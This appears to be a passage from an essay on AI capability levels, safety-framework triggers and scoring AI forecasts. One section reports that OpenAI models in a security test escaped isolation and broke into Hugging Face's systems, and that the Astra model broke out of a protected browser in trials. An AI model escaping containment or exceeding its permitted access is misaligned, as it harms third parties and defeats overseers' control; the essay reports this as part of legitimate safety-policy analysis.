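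This ladder has only one level, "has used AI", and it still predicted something about what happened next. The studies of programmers have two or three levels, based on whether a firm or developer uses autocomplete, an agent, or an agent that works alone. In both cases the levels are dated events that a researcher can find in a record, whereas nobody can say on which day a company became "future ready". A maturity model would be much easier to test if it replaced descriptions of culture with events like these, such as the first month in which AI approved a change to the company's software without a person reading it.

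### Do organizations set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on changes in AI's abilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work with checkable answers and on open-ended work, which makes up much of what organizations do.

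If they are right, we could forecast a capability level perfectly and still know little about when its effects would arrive. Interviews with businesses give this view some support. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. According to the interviewees, AI often paid off most where a company had redesigned jobs and the workplace to suit it, much as factory owners had to reorganize around the electric motor. They reported few layoffs but less hiring, as in Denmark. All the companies were Anthropic's customers, so the interviews don't cover firms that tried AI and gave up.

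The main reply is that capable AI could speed up its own deployment, a possibility Sarma and colleagues raise. Much of the work of adopting a technology is office work, such as connecting old databases, rewriting procedures, training staff and checking results. An AI that could do most office work could do a lot of this too, so the delay would shrink as AI improved. In the AI Futures Project's terms, a forecaster who expects AI that beats top specialists at nearly all mental work shouldn't also assume that human consultants will need twenty years to install it.

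So far AI has not removed the delay in software, where removing it ought to be easiest. Woodruff reports that 79 percent of the firms in Chen and Stratton's update had adopted AI tools for reviewing code, but people still did most of the reviewing. Firms may have good reasons for this, since someone has to answer for a change that takes down a payment system, and an AI's ability to review code doesn't settle whether it may approve changes or who is liable for them. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises 58 percent by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but it rises 341 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding does.

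Some firms have adopted AI without having to do much of the adapting themselves. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese e-commerce platform that built AI into the software its sellers already used to run their shops. Among firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), adopting the AI raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent. The smallest firms gained most in proportion, and the market as a whole grew, so adopters weren't just taking customers from other sellers. The platform developed the tools centrally and delivered them ready to use, and a small seller has few departments to reorganize and nobody to ask for approval. A bank or a ministry probably can't expect the same gains.

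AI adoption can also grow without every old organization changing, because new ones can start with AI and take their business. Yotzov and colleagues do find higher use of AI at younger firms. This would still take time, but founding and growing a company may be faster than reforming an old one.

If organizations set the pace, AI's effects should keep growing for years after a firm adopts it, even without a better model, whereas if capability sets the pace, the effects should jump when better models come out. The Danish gap did widen with time, but models were improving over the same period, so it fits either view. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on programmers followed the timing of major model launches, which favors capability, at least for the work that programmers do directly with AI. The much smaller gain they found in releases favors the organizational view. A forecaster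 might therefore reasonably use time horizons to predict how much code AI will write, but the time firms take to approve a change is probably a better guide to how much software reaches customers.

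## What happens when decisions depend on a level

A level can be useful even to someone who has no idea when AI will reach it. A government or company can decide in advance what it will do if a system reaches the level, gather evidence on whether any has, and act if one has. A level used this way is a trigger. The response may be as mild as reviewing a plan or as drastic as stopping a training run.

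Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend the mild kind. They give two examples: AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI that has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. Even these are hard to apply. Models did months of software work for Redwood Research, but the projects were easy to check and the models had some human guidance, so it isn't clear that they meet the first description. In August, AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and collaborated on over 90 percent, so whether Anthropic had passed the halfway mark depends on what "substantially" means.

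Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such signs as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but none of these events changed policy much on its own. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance, and they argue about its importance once AI crosses it.

The right trigger also depends on the decision. For security, Sarma and colleagues would respond to demonstrated abilities, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. For unemployment and retraining programs, they would wait for visible effects on jobs. But these programs take years to set up, so governments would have to build them before the trigger and expand them afterward.

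### Choosing what to watch

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to choose early-warning milestones, which they name after the canaries that coal miners used to detect bad air. It starts from an event that people want warning of, such as the arrival of high-level machine intelligence:

1. Experts list the milestones on the way to the event.
2. They draw a graph with an arrow from each milestone to those that depend on it.
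3. They pick out the milestones that many others depend on. These are the canaries.

Flexible memory is one candidate for an ability that several others depend on. It means storing information in a form that a system can retrieve and update as it learns more. A system needs compact representations first, because it can't usefully store everything it takes in. With flexible memory, it could reinterpret old data, learn from data that keeps changing, continue learning over time, and plan when rewards come long after the actions that earned them. A breakthrough in flexible memory would therefore deserve more attention than one in an ability that nothing else depends on.

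This improves on a plain list of milestones because it gives a reason to watch one rather than another. But the warning depends on the arrows being right. Developers can sometimes get around a missing ability, for example by giving an agent a file of notes in place of a better memory, and the canary gives no warning of dangers that don't depend on it. Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype and acknowledge that it assumes some delay between milestones. One canary ability could unlock the next ones so quickly that nobody has time to prepare.

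### Detection and lead time

Miners didn't need to know on which day gas would leak. They needed the canary to react to gas reliably, and early enough for them to get out. A trigger for AI has the same two requirements, and the second one is

$$L > D + R$$

Here *L* is the time between AI reaching the trigger level and reaching the dangerous one, *D* is how long people take to notice, and *R* is how long they take to respond.

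Suppose a company tests its models every three months, needs a month to analyze the results, and needs five months to build new safeguards. A model could cross the trigger level just after a test, so *D* can be as long as four months, and *L* has to exceed nine months. If *L* is 12 months, the trigger works no matter when AI reaches it. But if AI progress then doubles in speed, as METR estimated it had at Anthropic, *L* shrinks to six months and the trigger comes too late. The company would have to pick a lower level or build the safeguards in advance.

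So a trigger doesn't need a date, but it does require a forecast of the gap between two levels. This is usually easier to forecast than a date, because the company only needs to estimate the minimum gap.

In explaining a change to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a real case in which detection took too long. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests no longer show whether the risk is low or high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

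### Levels in company safety frameworks

The leading AI companies have published policies that attach safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. A model can be at a high level for one kind of danger and a low level for another.

| Company | Levels | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels (ASLs), of which the company has defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail | each ASL is a set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the model |
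| OpenAI | High and Critical | at High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | critical capability levels | protections against misuse and theft, depending on the danger |

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) refer to safeguards rather than abilities. A model needs the next level of safeguards once its abilities cross a threshold, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what safeguards such models would need.

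OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. An internal advisory group recommends how to treat a model, and the company's leaders decide.

Google DeepMind introduced its critical capability levels in May 2024. Each marks the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protections, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. The company designs its tests to raise an alert before a model reaches that point. In the first version of the framework, it aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, explicitly to secure lead time.

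### A level OpenAI could not rule out

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI came to this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High.

A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so a quick test was unlikely to determine whether a model had reached Critical.

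OpenAI acted as if Astra had reached the level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored everything the model did as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also slowed Astra's development and told the US administration about the delay.

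By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra with stronger safeguards two days after reaching its conclusion. At first, only a small group of testers got its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

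The precaution was right, and the release came only 27 days after the first warning. But the same framework had not prevented an earlier accident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how other models, running with reduced safeguards in a security test, escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not rated any of those models Critical, the level at which the framework requires safeguards during development, so the threshold was too high to prevent this accident during development.

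### Acting too early and too late

Acting when a level cannot be ruled out means accepting false alarms. Whether this is sensible depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. In an invented example, safeguards cost $20 million and prevent four-fifths of an expected harm of $500 million.

| | Model has reached the level | Model has not reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Company adds safeguards | 120 | 20 |
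| Company waits | 500 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the model has reached the level, adding safeguards is cheaper on average when

$$120p+20(1-p)<500p \;\Rightarrow\; p>0.05$$

The company should therefore act on any model with more than a 5 percent chance of being over the line, even though most of its alarms may be false. If ten models each have a 10 percent chance, it should expect nine false alarms. Acting on all ten would still cost 300 on average, while ignoring them would cost 500.

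Competition can change whether the company should act. If the delay lets a rival overtake the company, so that safeguards cost 200 instead of 20, acting is worthwhile only if the probability that the model has reached the level is above 50 percent. If rivals also release equally dangerous models without safeguards, the company's own safeguards might prevent only a fifth of the harm. Acting would then cost 600 if the model has reached the level, which is more than waiting would cost, so the company would not act even if it were certain that the model had reached the level.

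False alarms do harm in practice too. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's abilities would block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from excessive caution is easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They also note that anyone who assumes a large enough loss from a catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. The table has the same weakness, since replacing 500 with 50,000 would make even a 0.05 percent chance enough to justify precaution.

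### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

The new policy separates Anthropic's own commitments, which hold regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Some of the stricter security measures are now only recommendations, though GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now covers the ASLs in an appendix.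 Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions by the end of May.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Models had come close to its thresholds without clearly passing them, which gave it only a weak argument for other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly. And one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for the higher levels, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers.

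The first reason doesn't justify dropping the pause, because when it's unclear whether a model has reached a level, a company can act as if it has, as Anthropic says it did with ASL-3. The real argument is about competition, and it resembles the version of the table in which acting is never worthwhile. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

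A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the old policy had read as unconditional, so making it depend on rivals was a massive change. The objection seems right, because outsiders had reason to think that Anthropic would stop at a certain level, and the company withdrew that promise before reaching the levels where it would have been hardest to keep. OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025. Its framework, quoted in Fortune (2025), allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

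### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

If careful companies fall behind, the obvious remedy is to apply the same triggers to everyone, as OpenAI proposed in November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki wanted industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared measure. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

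The plan that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* has two principles. A company should have to show that it has enough safeguards before going past each capability threshold, and the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

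Here *N* is the number of words or pieces of words in the text, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is pretraining loss on a different scale, so OpenAI and Anthropic already track what they would need to calculate it.

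A continuous measure avoids arguments over whether a model has "critical" abilities, but the levels still need reference points. Perplexity doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people, and it mostly misses what models learn through reinforcement learning. Companies' scores would be comparable only if they tested on the same hidden text and divided it into the same units. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that would need a separate test.

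Constantin notes that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone settles these points, the proposal only describes what a trigger should look like.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued instead that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under that rule, nobody would first have to decide whether the model had reached a particular level, but developers would have to do the paperwork for harmless runs too.

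### How the stakes distort the measure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The resulting error can overstate or understate a company's level, depending on whether the company wants to reach it.

Companies want to reach flattering levels, so they have reason to train for the test. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer, but released a substantially different version to the public. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. The access gave outsiders a reason to doubt the result, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI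 trained on the answers. Companies can also announce a level without a test, as Brockman did when he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", according to Fried.

When reaching a level is costly, a company is tempted to score its model low. Suppose the company in the table would bear only a tenth of the harm, with the rest falling on other people. Its own losses would then be 50 without safeguards and 30 with them, and it would add safeguards only above a 50 percent chance, instead of 5 percent. It can score low without lying about the results, by testing a model without the best tools or demanding more proof before it declares a level. OpenAI avoided the first of these with Astra by reporting results for the version meant for approved security work, which has fewer restrictions than the ordinary one.

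A company's reluctance to declare a level is harder to document than boasting, because it leaves little evidence. Sarma and colleagues expect AI companies to hesitate to share figures on how much of their research AI does, for fear of rivals, regulators and bad publicity. In what may be a mild case, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research, when its private estimate was a speedup of just under 2x.

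OpenAI's handling of its own ladder also raised suspicions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. In August, the company was rewriting its framework as Astra approached the top level, Critical. But the conditions for Critical that it published on September 1 were the same as those of August 7, so it did not change them to keep Astra below that level.

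OpenAI declared Critical even though doing so brought delays and restrictions, which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry. But the declaration was also good advertising, because OpenAI was telling customers that the model was more capable at cybersecurity than any of its earlier ones. Developers may be more reluctant to declare a level that brings the same delays and restrictions but doesn't help sell the model, such as one for a tendency to deceive users.

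Forecasts can also change what they forecast. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was growing steadily, and this became a plan for the whole semiconductor industry because companies expected to lose to their rivals if they fell behind. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). A forecast that AI will soon reach some level could likewise attract the money and researchers that get it there.

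If reaching a level leads a company to add safeguards and no harm follows, critics can call the warning a false alarm. The lack of harm alone can't show whether they are right, because the safeguards may have prevented it.

### Outside assessors and hidden tests

To prevent training to the test, Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping questions hidden from developers, strictly controlling who can see them, and writing new ones every month or even for each run. They want organizations outside the AI companies to do this work and anyone who publishes a test to disclose who paid for it. OpenAI's new version of ExploitBench used fresh questions, but the company still wrote the test and graded its own model.

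The usual remedy for reluctance is to have someone else make the judgment. In certain circumstances, Anthropic's new policy requires outside experts without major conflicts of interest to review its risk reports with few or no redactions. In February its models did not yet meet the conditions that make a review compulsory, though the company was running trials. OpenAI supports testing by public institutions before release.

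The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest, but notes that Critical is still "OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI". It proposes a public registry of which systems have crossed important thresholds, on what evidence and with what safeguards. This would help outsiders check whether one company's Critical level matches a level on another company's scale.

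But outside review takes time, which makes *D* longer, so a company shouldn't wait for a verdict before adding safeguards. It could add them as soon as it can't rule out a level, as OpenAI did in August, and let the outside assessors decide when it may relax them.

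## How a ladder's forecasts are scored

A company that relies on a trigger also relies on a forecast of how long the next level will take. Whether such forecasts deserve trust depends on their past accuracy. A forecast needs a numerical probability to be scored, because "AI will probably reach Level 3 next year" is consistent with either outcome. Even "a 70 percent chance by December 31" can only be scored together with many other forecasts, since events with a 70 percent chance fail to happen three times in ten.

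### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared error of a probability. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$B=(p-o)^2$$

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Always saying 50 percent earns 0.25.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened:

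$$S=\begin{cases}\ln p & \text{if the event happened}\\ \ln(1-p) & \text{if it didn't}\end{cases}$$

It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Always saying 50 percent earns −0.69.

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If an event's true chance is *q*, the Brier score for a forecast *p* averages (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Some simple formulas lack this property. If the score were the plain gap between *p* and the outcome *o*, someone who believed 70 percent would do better by saying 100 percent (an average gap of 0.30) than by saying 70 (0.42).

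The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. When a level fails to arrive, a forecaster who was 99 percent sure of it gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who was 99.99 percent sure gets 0.9998, which is barely higher. Their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The log score therefore penalizes dangerous overconfidence better, but it also lets one surprise outweigh all the other forecasts in a short record.

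### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster uses a ladder to give each of many events a 70 percent chance, while the baseline forecast, made by extending a trend, gives each of them 50 percent. Their Brier scores are:

| | Ladder user | Baseline | Ladder user's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.24 |

If the events happen a share *f* of the time, the ladder user comes out ahead on average when

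$$0.16f>0.24(1-f)\;\Rightarrow\;f>0.6$$

The break-even point is almost the same with the log score, at 60.3 percent. The ladder user only has to be closer to the truth than the baseline.

If the events really do happen 70 percent of the time, the average lead is 0.04 per question. But on any one question the lead is either 0.16 or −0.24, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.183. The number of independent questions at which the expected lead reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance is

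$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\times0.183}{0.04}\right)^2\approx 81$$

Even with 81 questions, the ladder user would miss the threshold about half the time through bad luck. To have an 80 percent chance of passing it, the ladder user would need about 165 questions. Fewer are needed when the ladder user disagrees more strongly with the baseline: if the ladder user correctly forecasts 80 percent where the baseline is 50 percent, about 27 are enough.

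Forecasting tournaments often produce score gaps too small to show which side is better. In summer 2026, Metaculus matched ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time.

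Ladders are in a much worse position than tournaments. AI reaches each level once, perhaps years apart, and the ladder's makers may have rewritten the levels by then. A forecaster can multiply the questions by asking about each developer, each kind of work and several deadlines, but the answers will move together, because one new training method can carry every company to the next level within months. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions are worth only

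$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.2, 80 questions are worth fewer than five, and no number of questions is worth more than five.

The best way around this is to use small levels in unrelated fields. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) sets two tasks in each of five categories, and gives AI an 80 percent chance of managing one during the year and a 20 percent chance of managing the other. If the odds are right, AI should manage about five of the ten. By August, AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics and video. Even here, one outcome was ambiguous, because the mathematics task was to write a publishable paper from scratch. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in the field, but several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough.

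### Grading *AI 2027* by pace

The scenario *AI 2027* has been graded more than any other forecast of AI passing through levels, mostly without using either of these rules. Lifland and Kokotajlo reviewed its predictions for 2025 and asked how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Category | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
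| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | one of two curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the pace |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | | well behind |
| Computing power | | mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

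The overall figure of about 65 percent depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want these to dominate, so they averaged the categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. The individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. Giving computing power less weight is sensible, since the main uncertainty is what a given amount of it will achieve. But they chose the weights after seeing the results, and the choice changes the overall figure by up to 26 points.

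There are two figures for time horizons because of a graphing error. The curve that the forecasters published in April 2025 was steeper than their model's central path for a scenario of this speed. Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve but were slightly ahead of the central path. The central path is better for working out what happens next, but the forecasters' record should be scored against the published curve because that is what readers saw.

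Progress in speeding up research looked slow mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original estimate for the start of the scenario. AI was less useful than in the scenario, but that doesn't mean it was improving at a small fraction of the predicted speed.

In August the forecasters graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of roughly 70 to 90 percent and uses 75 as its summary. The new grade leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly, and the predictions on computing power for late 2025. It also grades public and internal research speed-ups separately. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but the rise from 65 to 75 percent isn't a clean measure of AI catching up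 with the scenario, because the two grades cover different predictions. The largest miss was on how much the public cares about AI. The scenario's section for mid-2026 also had China consolidating its AI projects, which did not appear to have happened.

Two more predictions can soon be scored, and the early evidence is mixed. The central path predicts a time horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, at 80 percent success by the end of 2026. METR's latest figure is 27 hours at the easier standard of 50 percent success, so this looks like a large miss, unless METR's harder tasks hide most of the progress. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would have $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026, and actual revenue seems close to or above that.

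Grading by pace can show whether events are running ahead of a scenario or behind it, and Kokotajlo uses it to adjust his dates. He calculates that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's speed, and in early 2028 at 60 percent. Grading by pace can't show whether the forecasters' probabilities were good, because a scenario doesn't include probabilities. The scenario also wasn't everyone's central forecast. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts was 2031.

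Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also provides a partial baseline, since it analyzes a survey in which other people forecast the same year. Respondents expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by December, and the best result was 81 percent, so *AI 2027*'s most conspicuous miss was common. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, while the scenario came close on the leading company's revenue.

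### Counting hits

A simpler method is to list the predictions and count how many came true. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), posted on LessWrong in April, did this for 53 predictions from the same scenario:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 predictions, or 51 percent of the total. The share rises to 61 percent if the nine untestable predictions are excluded. Confirmed predictions alone make up 26 percent of the total. One person approves every status, using evidence that AI agents gather, and also publishes the counterevidence. The main flaw is that no status means "wrong", so a failed prediction can only be marked "behind", however long it stays there.

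It is also harder to identify the prediction in a story than in a question with a deadline. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws, an ability that emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The tracker matches this to an AI that the scenario places in early 2027, and so lists it as about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who had contributed to the original timelines, compares the same event to a passage about late 2025, in which an earlier AI becomes a good hacker by learning to code. That comparison makes it several months late. The forecaster found the parallels unnerving and moved a forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031, but conceded that a story is hard to evaluate for accuracy.

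Even a plain lag can mislead when it is measured over a short period. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that reality was only one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. But the scenario had come out less than six months earlier, so progress was at about 83 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the lag would grow to four months over two years.

Clear verdicts help, but a hit rate can't be judged without knowing how likely each prediction was. The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial hits. A rate of 48 percent would be impressive if each prediction had a 20 percent chance of coming true, but poor if they were all near-certain. A forecaster can also raise the rate by making safer predictions.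 Scorecards also favor predictions that are easy to check. In a two-year scorecard for the essay *Situational Awareness*, the grader warns that the most concrete predictions get graded while strategic ones that may matter more do not.

### What forecasters got wrong, and in which direction

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts.

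The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's March 2025 article projected that, if existing trends merely continued, models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. A ladder is worth using only if it is more accurate than forecasts like these, and in this period the trend projections were far enough off that a ladder could have been much more accurate.

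Todd's comparison shows the direction of people's errors well but is weaker evidence of who is skilled at forecasting. When progress is faster than nearly everyone expected, the most bullish group looks best on many questions, and those results may all reflect the same surprise. A slower year and a half could reverse the ranking.

Levermore (2023) used a proper scoring rule. In 2016 AI Impacts had asked machine learning researchers when AI would manage various narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code. Levermore judged which of 32 such milestones AI had met by February 2023 and compared the results with the median forecasts. About nine should have come true, and ten had. The experts' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore then altered their forecasts to see whether other versions would have done better:

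| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

Levermore takes the last row as slight evidence that the experts knew which abilities would come first. But that row comes from a single shuffle, which scored worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles. Levermore's method was somewhat harsh on the experts, because it rounded most of their probabilities down to the nearest of 10, 50 or 90 percent. A more demanding baseline is a forecaster who knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones would come true and gave each one a 28 percent chance. That forecaster would have scored 0.216, against 0.2125 for the experts before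 rounding. The experts were good at judging how many milestones would be reached, but hardly better than a flat guess at judging which ones. This is discouraging for ladders, because their main purpose is to predict the order of milestones.

The score also depends on how the milestones are judged. According to an edit note on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a forum copy of the post, changing the verdict on two milestones moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. This change is nearly as large as the difference between the experts' real forecasts and the version with slightly shorter waits.

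Good short-term scores may not carry over to later levels. The same experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of producing and proving top-quality theorems by 2026 and a 50 percent chance by 2066. If this year's proofs count, AI reached that milestone about 40 years before the median date. One such surprise doesn't show that the forecasts were bad, since a tenth of events with a 10 percent chance should happen, but someone grading the forecasts in 2023 could not have foreseen it.

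### An AI research intern by September 2026

The deadline for one of OpenAI's levels has already arrived. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). He did not give a probability for either date.

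Descriptions of the intern varied. The Information understood the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to mean systems that do AI research at the level of a research intern. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* added that the intern should significantly accelerate human research. In March 2026, a summary of Heaven (2026) in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* described an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks that take a person a few days.

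On September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition keeps the goal's task length of a few days but replaces "autonomous" with "under human direction".

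The post has plenty of evidence that OpenAI's researchers rely on agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, misreads this as three days of research output. OpenAI was counting the agents' working time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) correctly reads the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

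The evidence on success is more relevant. An AI classifier judged the outcomes of tasks researchers delegated to agents, and success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But in the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the rising success rate partly reflects their getting better at judging what agents can do. In July, The Information reported a more direct comparison with interns. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, though that is one employee's preference.

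So whether the forecast came true depends on which question a forecaster answered:

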